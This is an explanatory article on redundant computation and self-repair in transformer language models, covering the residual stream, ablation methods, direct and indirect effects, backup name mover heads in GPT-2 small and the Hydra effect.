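# Redundant computation and self-repair in transformers: when several layers compute the same variable

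## Background: layers that add to a shared stream, and how their effects are measured

Redundant computation in a language model means that several parts of the network separately work out the same thing about a text. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token. To find out what one layer contributes, researchers often delete its output and see how the prediction changes. It often changes less than expected. In what researchers call self-repair, later layers change their own output in response to the deletion and restore much of what it removed.

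If a model completes the sentence "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna", it has computed which name is the indirect object. A quantity like this is a variable, and it counts as one variable whether the model computes it in one layer or in six. Redundant computation and self-repair both depend on the fact that layers add their results to a common total.

### The residual stream

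Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither one replaces the vector it receives. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the vector z at one token position after layer l is

z^l = z^(l-1) + a^l + m^l

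where a^l is the output of the attention sublayer and m^l the output of the MLP. Start from the token's embedding z^0, apply this L times, and the final vector is just a long sum:

z^L = z^0 + (a^1 + m^1) + (a^2 + m^2) + … + (a^L + m^L)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from it through a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The total can be broken down further, because an attention sublayer's output is itself the sum of the outputs of several heads working in parallel.

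Within a layer, attention usually runs first, and the MLP reads the stream with the attention output already added. The Pythia models, a family of open models common in this research, run the two in parallel (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*), so an MLP's output cannot depend on the attention heads in its own layer.

Because layers add their outputs to the stream, several layers can contribute to the same variable. Suppose a direction d in the stream stands for "the indirect object is Anna". If layer 5 adds 2d and layer 9 adds 3d, the stream contains 5d, and any later layer that projects the stream onto d gets 5. It would get the same 5 if either layer had added all 5d alone, or if ten layers had added 0.5d each. The total doesn't show how much each layer contributed, and nothing in the arithmetic favours using a single layer.

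A second consequence is that the 3d layer 9 adds may depend on layer 5's 2d, because that 2d is already in the stream layer 9 reads. If layer 5 is removed, layer 9 receives a different input, and the fact that layers add to the stream doesn't determine whether layer 9 will still write 3d, or write 5d or nothing instead.

Once a layer has added something to the stream, it stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this by reading in a vector and writing out its negative. They offered "memory management" as a possible explanation, since the stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons writing to it. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLPs so far have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions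 to carry their results. Cancellation also comes up often in the study of self-repair.

### From the stream to a prediction

At the last layer the model turns the stream into one score per token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities. Two steps lie between the stream and the logits. The first is a normalisation that rescales the vector to a standard size. In the variant called RMSNorm it is

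RMSNorm(z) = (z / σ(z)) G, where σ(z) = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of dimensions and G is a diagonal matrix of learned gains. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias.) The second step multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per token, so a token's logit is the dot product of the rescaled stream with that token's column. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the average logit before comparing logits.

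Layers normalise their own input too. *MoRFI* (2026), a paper on identifying features in language models, gives layer equations with the usual arrangement, in which normalisation changes only the copy of the stream that a sublayer reads. The sum above therefore still holds exactly. Only the division by σ, which depends on all the layers' outputs together, stops the logits from being a sum as well.

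### Features, and one dictionary per layer

Researchers commonly assume that a variable corresponds to a direction in the stream, called a feature, and that the variable is more strongly present the further the stream vector extends along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines features more broadly, as any geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and matters causally to it. It treats the linear version as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Work on redundancy mostly keeps to directions because directions can be added up.

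According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher cannot identify the features by examining one neuron at a time.

The standard tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It's a small network that learns a dictionary of directions for the activations at one place in the model, say the residual stream after layer 12. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list z of mostly zero coefficients, and its decoder D adds up the corresponding dictionary directions to rebuild h. In the classic form, training minimises

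‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes large coefficients, which in practice pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is meant to match a feature the model uses, but it may not, so the two terms should be kept distinct. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and varied only the random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. The latents an SAE learns therefore depend partly on the model and partly on chance in the SAE's training.

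An SAE is trained on activations from one place in a model, so researchers cover a whole model by training one per layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains in its account of SAEs that the stream at any layer holds the sum of everything written so far. If layer 5 writes 2d and no later layer cancels it, 2d is in the stream after every layer from 5 onward. Each of those layers' SAEs has to reconstruct a vector that includes d, so training encourages each one to use a latent for d. No weight connects the dictionary of layer 6 to that of layer 7, so nothing marks their two latents as the same variable. A variable that stays in the stream from layer 5 through layer 20 can therefore appear as sixteen separate latents.

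*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), which traces features from layer to layer, cites an earlier finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most features in the residual stream change little across layers.

The repetition so far arises only because what one layer wrote persists in the stream. Dictionaries trained on what each layer writes, such as an SAE on MLP outputs, avoid it, because a vector already in the stream isn't part of the MLP's output unless the MLP writes it again. But they list a variable once for every layer that writes it. Duplicates in a set of residual-stream SAEs are therefore weak evidence that the model repeats a computation, and duplicates among dictionaries of layer outputs are somewhat better evidence. Crosscoders, described in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and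 colleagues, 2024), and cross-layer transcoders are later tools that learn from several layers at once and can give such copies a common latent.

### Three ways to remove a component

A dictionary describes what is present at a layer. To learn whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it, most often by ablation, which means running the model, overwriting the component's output with another value, and letting the run continue. Choosing the replacement is difficult because a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The ablation tests in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) start from this problem. Three replacements are common.

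Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the easiest method to code, but the component's output was probably never exactly zero during training, so later layers may respond as much to the unusual input as to the missing information.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) averages over corrupted versions of the task's prompts. The choice of reference set matters because the average retains whatever all its texts have in common.

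Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on a different, randomly chosen text, so every inserted value is one the network really produces. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled option. It is also noisy, because a single replacement text may happen to favour the same answer, so they averaged the effects over 15 alternative prompts. They stress that averaging effects over many runs differs from mean ablation, which averages the component's outputs before running the model. For example, if a head writes +d on half of all texts and −d on the other half, mean ablation inserts zero, a value the head never produces, while resampling inserts +d or −d.

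*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head whose mean output is useful regardless of the text can therefore look essential under zero ablation and dispensable under mean ablation.

An ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing the method used, because different methods can give very different results. *Through the Looking Glass* describes an experiment that kept only a chosen set of components and replaced the outputs of all the others. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled. The paper attributes the gap to the fact that most of what a model writes at a position pushes away from the token it ends up predicting,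 and zeros remove that opposition.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Changing a component's output can change the logits by two routes. The component's vector is part of the final sum, so changing it shifts the logits directly. Later components also read the altered stream, and their outputs may change in response. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with interventions, has terms for these two effects, and McGrath and colleagues apply them to language models.

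Write do(Z = z′) for the act of forcing component Z to output z′, whatever its inputs would have made it produce. Let u be the prompt and Y the logit of one chosen token. Y(u) is then the logit in the untouched model, and Y(u | do(Z = z′)) the logit after the intervention. The total effect lets everything downstream respond:

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

An ordinary ablation measures this. For the direct effect, one also holds all other components, M, at the values m(u) they had in the untouched run:

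DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

The indirect effect does the reverse. Z keeps its ordinary value z, while the other components take the values m̃ that go with the ablation:

IE = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u)

The formula in *The Hydra Effect* takes m̃ from a run on the alternative prompt. For studying self-repair, it is more useful to set m̃ to the values that later components take when only Z has changed, because these values show how the components respond to that one ablation. With this choice, and with σ fixed, the total effect is exactly the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

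Measuring a direct effect might seem to require a special run with every other component frozen. It doesn't. If σ keeps the value from the untouched run, the logit of token i is a plain sum over the embedding and all the layer outputs, each one multiplied by G and by w, the column of W_U for that token, and divided by σ. Replace a^l with ã, leave every other term alone, and subtract the old logit from the new. Everything cancels except

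DE = (ã − a^l) G w / σ

Under zero ablation, ã is zero, and the direct effect is minus the logit obtained by passing a^l alone through the normalisation and the unembedding. Under resampling, ã adds a term that is usually small, because the output from an unrelated text seldom favours the same token. A single ordinary run therefore gives the direct effects of all components, so many papers drop the minus sign and call the unembedded output the direct effect, which is positive when the component promotes the token. Only components at the final token position have a direct effect, because anything written at an earlier position must pass through an attention head before it can affect the logit.

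Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a small example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The ablation has a direct effect of −0.5 and a total effect of −0.2, and they measure self-repair as the difference, 0.3.

That 0.3 may come from a change in σ rather than from later layers. Ablation often shortens the stream vector, which lowers σ, and dividing by a smaller σ enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the token's logit was 15 and the old σ is 1.02 times the new one. The rescaling adds 0.3 to the existing logit and raises the head's lost contribution to 0.51, so the net change is −0.21. This is close to the result in the example, even though no later layer has compensated for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio of old σ to new σ for one head of Pythia-160M,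 on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded one on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

McGrath and colleagues argue that the total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution to the logits and may also break later components that relied on its output. Early layers fit this picture well. They have almost no direct effect and a large total effect, since nearly all their influence passes through other layers. But in the 7-billion-parameter model the researchers tested, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. The argument accounts for later components that fail when their input changes and for those that are unaffected, but not for components that start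 to compensate for the ablated layer, or that had been counteracting it and now stop.

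## Five ways one variable comes to appear in several layers

Suppose that per-layer dictionaries have a latent for "this text is in French" at layer 5 and another at layer 6, and that both are active on the same sentences. The model may be working out the language twice, but at least four other arrangements produce the same pair of latents, and they behave differently when someone removes a layer. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on dictionaries that span several layers, lists three origins for such features: they can emerge over successive stages of inference, persist in the residual stream, or come from several MLPs working in parallel. A later layer may also strengthen a feature already in the stream, or compute the variable only when an earlier layer has failed to.

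The literature doesn't always distinguish these cases. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses "cross-layer superposition" to mean a small number of features, active at the same time in several layers, that encode one concept. That description fits both a feature that one layer writes and later layers leave unchanged, and a feature that two layers compute together. The narrower sense, joint computation by layers acting almost in parallel, is more useful here.

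### Two layers as almost parallel branches

Write x for the vector that layer 5 receives, and f₁ and f₂ for everything that layers 5 and 6 add to the stream. After layer 6 the stream is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

Because the stream is a sum, x reaches layer 6 whatever layer 5 does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore redraw two successive layers side by side, as "almost parallel branches" that both start from x and both add to the same total. The "almost" is there because of one extra edge, which runs from layer 5 to layer 6. Layer 6's output splits in the same way:

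f₂(x + f₁(x)) = f₂(x) + [f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)]

The first part is what layer 6 would add if layer 5's output were missing from its input. The part in brackets is the change that the extra edge makes.

The five arrangements differ in the sizes of these two parts. To compare them, let d be the direction for "this text is in French", and suppose that in every case the stream contains 6d after layer 6 on an ordinary French sentence. (All the amounts of d below are invented.)

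### Persistence

In the simplest arrangement, only one layer computes the variable. Layer 5 detects French words and adds 6d. Layer 6 adds nothing along d, with or without layer 5, so both parts of its output are zero in that direction. The later latents appear only because the 6d stays in the residual stream.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example of how quickly such latents multiply. Two features are in the stream from layer L through layer L+4. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third feature, say one that represents both being present, which also persists to L+4. Separate SAEs for each layer need ten latents for the first two features and three for the third, or 13 latents for three variables. A causal diagram of these latents needs 14 arrows. Ten merely connect a feature to itself one layer on, and four connect the first two features to the third at the two layers that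 compute it. An ideal crosscoder, whose latents span layers, would need three latents and two arrows.

The total would still be 13 if layer L+2 computed the third feature alone, so we can't tell from the total how many layers compute it. Dictionaries of MLP outputs would have two latents for the third feature if both layers write it and one if only L+2 does.

Real features are less stable than this. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most crosscoder latents were far more stable from layer to layer than chance, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. A vector that no layer changes cannot rotate, so they concluded that residual connections do not simply relay these features. Comparing the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output suggested that MLPs pass on many features in a different direction but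 without nonlinear change. An MLP that does this writes the variable again without computing anything new about it.

### Parallel computation

Suppose instead that layer 5 responds to accented letters, layer 6 responds to short words such as "le" and "dans", and each adds 3d. Both kinds of evidence are already in x, so layer 6 would add its 3d even if layer 5 were absent. In the notation above, f₂(x) is 3d and the bracket is zero. This is parallel computation, or cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues think it might be quite natural in a model that has more layers than the computation has steps, because a one-step computation could then happen in any of several layers or be split between them. Under the superposition hypothesis, a feature usually uses several neurons, which need not be in the same layer.

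Several layers can each compute part of a variable, rather than each holding a complete but weaker copy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes networks that compute the AND of every pair of input features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, because the pairs share neurons. The neurons of such a network could be scattered at random over ten layers, with its inputs and outputs kept in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. No layer's output could then disturb another layer's input, and the total after the tenth layer would be exactly what one wide layer would have produced. After the fifth layer the results would be half-finished, and an SAE trained there would have to fit partial sums. Removing one of the ten layers would probably damage many of the results a little, because the other nine don't hold complete copies.

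Small trained networks also find solutions of this kind. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a network learns to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, few of them active at once, using only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying how strongly it reads an input by how strongly it writes the matching output, and found that single functions relied on neurons in both MLPs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) extends the experiment to 102 functions and 51 neurons in three MLPs. The computation in these networks isn't purely parallel, because they use the same direction in the stream for an input and its output. A neuron in the second MLP that reads an input therefore also reads whatever the first MLP has added to the corresponding output.

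Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, ran pairs of neighbouring layers in parallel in Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They replaced f₂(x + f₁(x)) with f₂(x), so that both layers of a pair read the same input. Doing this to all the pairs from layer 4 to layer 29 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.2 to 9.1. Pruning a layer did more harm than running two in parallel. The layers evidently contribute something, and much of that contribution doesn't depend on the layer just before.

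The paper seems to understate the loss by calling it minor, because a rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 is about 0.38 nats of extra loss per token. The experiment also left most of the model's sequential structure in place, because 26 layers form 325 pairs and it cut only the 13 edges between partners. Grouping layers in threes worked less well, and running layers 17 to 27 as a single parallel block raised perplexity to 9.3, slightly more than pairing all 26 layers did. Perplexity averages over everything the layers do, so it cannot show whether the model computes any particular variable in parallel.

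Attention layers may share work in the same way. In a preliminary 2025 update, Anthropic's interpretability team reported evidence of attention representations that extend across layers.

### Amplification

In amplification, layer 5 adds 3d, and layer 6 reads that 3d and adds another 3d. Layer 6 does not respond to the French words themselves, so without layer 5 it would add nothing. This means f₂(x) is zero and layer 6's whole contribution comes through the extra edge.

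Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe what looks like a long example of this. They replaced each MLP with a per-layer transcoder and traced how the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other in a chain. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, and the paper leaves open how far the model itself does the same thing.

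A feature's growth across layers is not enough to tell amplification from parallel computation. In both invented examples, the stream contains no d before layer 5, 3d after layer 5 and 6d after layer 6. Lindsey and colleagues met the same problem with real features in 2024. They plotted the strength of 50 randomly chosen crosscoder latents at each layer, and most peaked at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. They cautioned that gradual formation is consistent with cross-layer superposition but could have other explanations, such as one layer producing the feature outright and the next amplifying it. They thought a confident answer would need more research, ideally an analysis of the circuits involved.

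### Dormant backups

A dormant backup can compute the variable from the original evidence, but writes nothing while the feature is already in the stream. Say that layer 5 adds 6d. The French words in x would lead layer 6 to add 4d, except that layer 6 also reads d with a negative weight, so the amount it writes is

max(0, 4 − s)

where s is the strength of d in its input. With layer 5 intact, s is 6 and layer 6 writes nothing. With layer 5's output gone, s is 0 and layer 6 writes 4d. So f₂(x) is 4d, and the extra edge contributes −4d.

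On ordinary text this is indistinguishable from persistence, because layer 6 writes zero every time. The backup is visible only under an intervention or on a sentence where layer 5 fails to detect the French. The backup heads that researchers have found in real models are less extreme, since they contribute a little even when the model is intact. A layer that writes in the opposite direction to d whenever d is present would also reduce the effect of removing layer 5, even though it never computes the variable.

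### Chains of steps

Sometimes the two latents stand for different but correlated variables. Suppose layer 5 detects only that the latest word is French, and writes 6e along another direction, e. Layer 6 reads e together with the surrounding context and adds 6d, for "this text is in French". The two variables agree on most text, but differ in an English sentence that ends in "déjà vu". As with amplification, layer 6 would add nothing without layer 5, and its whole contribution comes through the extra edge.

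Ameisen and colleagues show why some computations need an intermediate step. Take a unit that reads two numbers, adds up what it receives from each, and fires if the total is positive. Suppose it should fire whenever the numbers sum to 5. Let p(a, b) be its total for the numbers a and b. Because p is one term for the first number plus one for the second (and perhaps a constant),

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

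If the unit fires on 1+4 and on 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must also be positive. The unit then also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which sums to 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore cannot be computed directly from the inputs in one step.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the researchers found latents for the intermediate step. On 36+59, a latent for final digits 6 and 9 feeds into one for "the sum ends in 5". Both are active on this problem, but only the second would also be active on 7+8. The two are easy to confuse. The researchers at first mistook a 6-and-9 latent for one about the sum because they were judging by the texts on which it was active.

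Some indirect evidence suggests that certain tasks depend on chains more than others do. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) ran a model's middle layers in parallel and passed the average of their outputs to the final layers. Performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. This may be because such problems take several dependent steps, but performance on a harder benchmark might also be the first to drop under any kind of damage.

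### What four tests show

The first two tests in the table compare latents from residual-stream dictionaries after layers 5 and 6. The other two remove one layer's write, or both, and measure how much of the original 6d remains in the stream after layer 6. Removing a single layer's write takes two columns because the result depends on which layer's write is removed.

| Arrangement | Correlation on ordinary text | Similarity of directions | Left without layer 5 | Left without layer 6 | Left without both |
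|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Near perfect | Near perfect | 0 | 6d | 0 |
| Parallel computation | High | High if both layers write along d, lower otherwise | 3d | 3d | 0 |
| Amplification | Near perfect | High, unless layer 6 writes along a new direction | 0 | 3d | 0 |
| Dormant backup | Near perfect | Near perfect | 4d | 6d | 0 |
| Chain of steps | High wherever the two variables agree | Usually low | 0 | 0 (6e remains) | 0 |

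Correlation is nearly useless for telling the five apart on ordinary text. Texts chosen to separate two variables, like the "déjà vu" sentence, can expose a chain. Comparing directions helps somewhat more, but one variable can change direction between layers because of the drift that Lindsey and colleagues found, and two related variables may well have overlapping directions. Switching to dictionaries of layer outputs rules out persistence and dormant backups, because layer 6 writes nothing along d in either case.

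Removing layer 5 alone leaves nothing under persistence, amplification or a chain, so it cannot distinguish them. Removing layer 6 alone leaves 6d under persistence, 3d under amplification and 0 under a chain.

Removing both always leaves zero here. If some d remained in a real model, another component would have to be writing it. The joint loss is also a useful baseline for comparison. It is always 6d, while the losses from the two single removals add up to 6d under persistence and parallel computation, 9d under amplification, 12d in a chain, and only 2d with a dormant backup.

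All of this concerns the strength of d in the stream, and measuring only the model's predictions may suggest something different. Suppose a later layer needs only 2d to switch to French vocabulary. In the parallel case, the model then still switches if either layer is removed, but not if both are. Each layer looks like a backup for the other, although neither has responded to the other's removal.

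A more direct test is to cut the extra edge for this one variable by subtracting layer 5's write from layer 6's input while leaving it in the stream. The result is still 6d under persistence and parallel computation, but it falls to 3d under amplification and to zero in a chain. With a dormant backup it rises to 10d, because layer 6 adds its 4d to the 6d still there. Calvo González and colleagues cut this edge for whole layers, but cutting it for a single variable requires knowing the variable's direction.

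### Which of these are redundancy

Strictly speaking, a variable is redundant when a second component also computes it, or would compute it if the first one failed. Parallel computation and dormant backups both qualify, though layers are poor substitutes for one another when each holds only a fraction of the result, as in the scattered AND network. Persistence doesn't qualify, even if it produces many latents, because only one layer writes the variable. A chain doesn't either, because its two latents represent two different variables.

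Amplification provides partial redundancy. Removing layer 6 leaves the variable at half strength, but removing layer 5 eliminates it, because layer 6 does not compute the language independently.

A single layer can combine several of these arrangements. For example, if layer 6 adds 3d in the intact model but only 1d without layer 5, then 1d of its original write is parallel computation and 2d is amplification. If it instead adds 5d without layer 5, it computes the variable in parallel and also has reserve capacity, and the extra 2d is self-repair.

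## Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues first documented self-repair in a language model. They had traced how a small model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To check whether they had missed anything, they removed the three attention heads that seemed to supply the answer, and the model still answered almost as well as before.

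### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task, indirect object identification, is to produce the name that the last clause doesn't repeat, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored the model by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the correct one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

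They explained most of this behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry that information to the last token, where it steers the later name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three main ones are 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0. On average they gave the correct name 59% of their attention. To confirm that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

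Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the correct name and reduce its logit, which lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help by making the model's predictions less confident, because the training loss is very high for confident mistakes.

Since each role in the circuit had several heads, the researchers wondered if they had overlooked more name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three known name movers at once with averages over sentences that have the same grammar but contain three unrelated names, so no single name is the plausible indirect object. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

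They then remeasured each remaining head's effect on the logits. Their method holds the other heads fixed but lets later MLPs respond, so it measures slightly more than the direct effect defined earlier. Heads that had contributed a little before the removal were now the main contributors. The researchers selected eight of them, using a cut-off they acknowledged was arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. More generally, a backup head is an attention head that contributes little in the intact model and much more once another head is removed.

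Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and one mostly copies "John". The paper gives conflicting accounts of the last, head 9.7. According to the main text, it copies the repeated subject, but according to the appendix, it writes against that name.

Both negative name movers opposed the correct name less than before, and 10.7 began to support it, so part of the recovery came from weaker opposition. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later explained this by replacing only the part of the negative heads' input that comes from the name movers. In the intact model, the negative heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, the gap was just 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Their attention to the target evidently depends on the name movers' output, and without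 it they have no particular name to suppress. Both heads are counterweights, meaning later components that oppose earlier ones in the intact model.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found a similar result. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, as expected if the backups are normally dormant.

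Even with the backups included, the 2022 circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Some sets left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. They didn't know what had produced the backups, but guessed it was dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes some of a network's activations at every step so that the network learns to tolerate faulty parts. They also left open whether the effect existed outside this task.

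### Whole layers in a model trained without dropout

A year later, McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a very different setting. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout. The prompts were 1,209 incomplete statements of fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token.

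The researchers ran the intact model and recorded how much each attention layer and MLP directly added to the logit. They then applied resample ablation to one layer, k, and recorded these direct effects again, averaging over 15 replacement prompts. Layers before k cannot change, and the direct effect of layer k itself drops to about zero, so any change after k is a response to the ablation.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its contribution substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they conceded that the comparison is loose. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the logit of the leading token, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

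To measure the whole response, the researchers added up the changes in all the later layers. For an ablated attention layer k, the compensatory effect is

CE = Σ ΔDE(a^l) for l = k+1, …, L  +  Σ ΔDE(m^l) for l = k, …, L

Here a^l and m^l are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, L is the last layer, and ΔDE is a component's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The MLP sum starts at k because the MLP of layer k comes after that layer's attention. When the ablated component is an MLP, both sums start at k+1.

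In an invented example, an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit. After it is removed, later attention layers go from adding 0.3 to adding 1.1, and later MLPs go from subtracting 1.0 to subtracting 0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which offsets 70% of the loss, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The formula does not distinguish between a backup adding more and opposing components subtracting less, and it has no separate term for the final normalisation.

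For each layer, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect with the compensatory effect across the prompts. The two were weakly related in the early layers, which have almost no direct effect to replace, and in the last layers, which have few layers after them to respond. The relation was strong in between and peaked at layer 23, where the compensatory response explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This percentage measures how predictable the response was. The slope of the fitted line measures how much of the loss the response restored. The slope was below one at every layer past 13, and in the middle layers the responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

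The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, more of it came from changes in attention. By layer 22 the MLP response was considerably more predictive, and at layer 23, where compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from MLPs that had been suppressing the leading token and now suppressed it less. The paper attributes the 92% at that layer to the Hydra effect, although hardly any of the compensation there came from attention.

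### Erasure and self-repair as equations

McGrath and colleagues reduced the two responses to a small model. An input u sets an earlier component to x = u, and a later component f adds to it:

y = x + f(x, u)

They asked which functions f would leave the output y unchanged if someone forced x to zero. One answer is erasure:

f(x, u) = −x

The other is self-repair:

f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

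If u = 3, the intact output under erasure is 3 − 3 = 0, and the output after the ablation is 0 − 0 = 0. Under self-repair, the intact output is 3 + 0 = 3, and the output after the ablation is 0 + 3 = 3. In both cases the ablation has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of zero. The later component needs only x for erasure, but it needs u for self-repair, which requires it to have its own access to the evidence.

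In practice, erasure is usually partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an earlier component adds x to a logit, which causes a later one to add −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the earlier component also removes the −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the direct loss is x. The measured self-repair is 0.7x, even though no other component has replaced the lost contribution.

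A third function, not in their paper, shows how little a single ablation can establish:

f(x, u) = u − x

This later component always computes u and always cancels x. It gives the same outputs as the self-repair function both in the intact model, where x = u, and after the ablation, where x = 0. The two differ only at intermediate values of x, such as x = u/2, where the self-repair function gives y = 1.5u and this component gives y = u. Distinguishing them therefore requires experiments that vary the strength of an intervention, like those in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

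### Single heads on ordinary text

Both early studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers, a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used text from The Pile, the large general collection used to train the Pythia models, and ran most models on a million tokens. Each head has a large direct effect on few tokens, so they focused on the 2% where that effect was largest.

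Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, so the effect doesn't depend on special prompts or on removing whole layers. The repair was imperfect, since ablating these heads still lowered the logit of the correct token, but by less than their direct effect.

Self-repair was also very noisy. In Pythia-410M, the researchers plotted four heads over 5,000 tokens. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 were repaired on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For head 20.14, the researchers found no clear relation between its direct effect and the loss after its removal, even though its direct effect was significant.

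They had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, but the results were not cleaner. The regular pattern in Chinchilla may be partly due to its uniform prompts, and averaging over 15 replacements would also have removed some noise.

### The share due to normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were repaired too. This seemed impossible at first, because no head or MLP comes after them. Attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation remains.

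As in the earlier 0.3-logit example, the repair comes from a smaller normalisation factor σ. Let r be the final stream and w the direction of the correct token, so that the logit is r·w / σ. If an ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the factor to σ′, the new logit is

(r + Δh)·w / σ′ = (σ/σ′)(logit + ΔDE)

and the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔDE

The first term is the gain from rescaling the existing logit, and the second is the expected loss, slightly enlarged.

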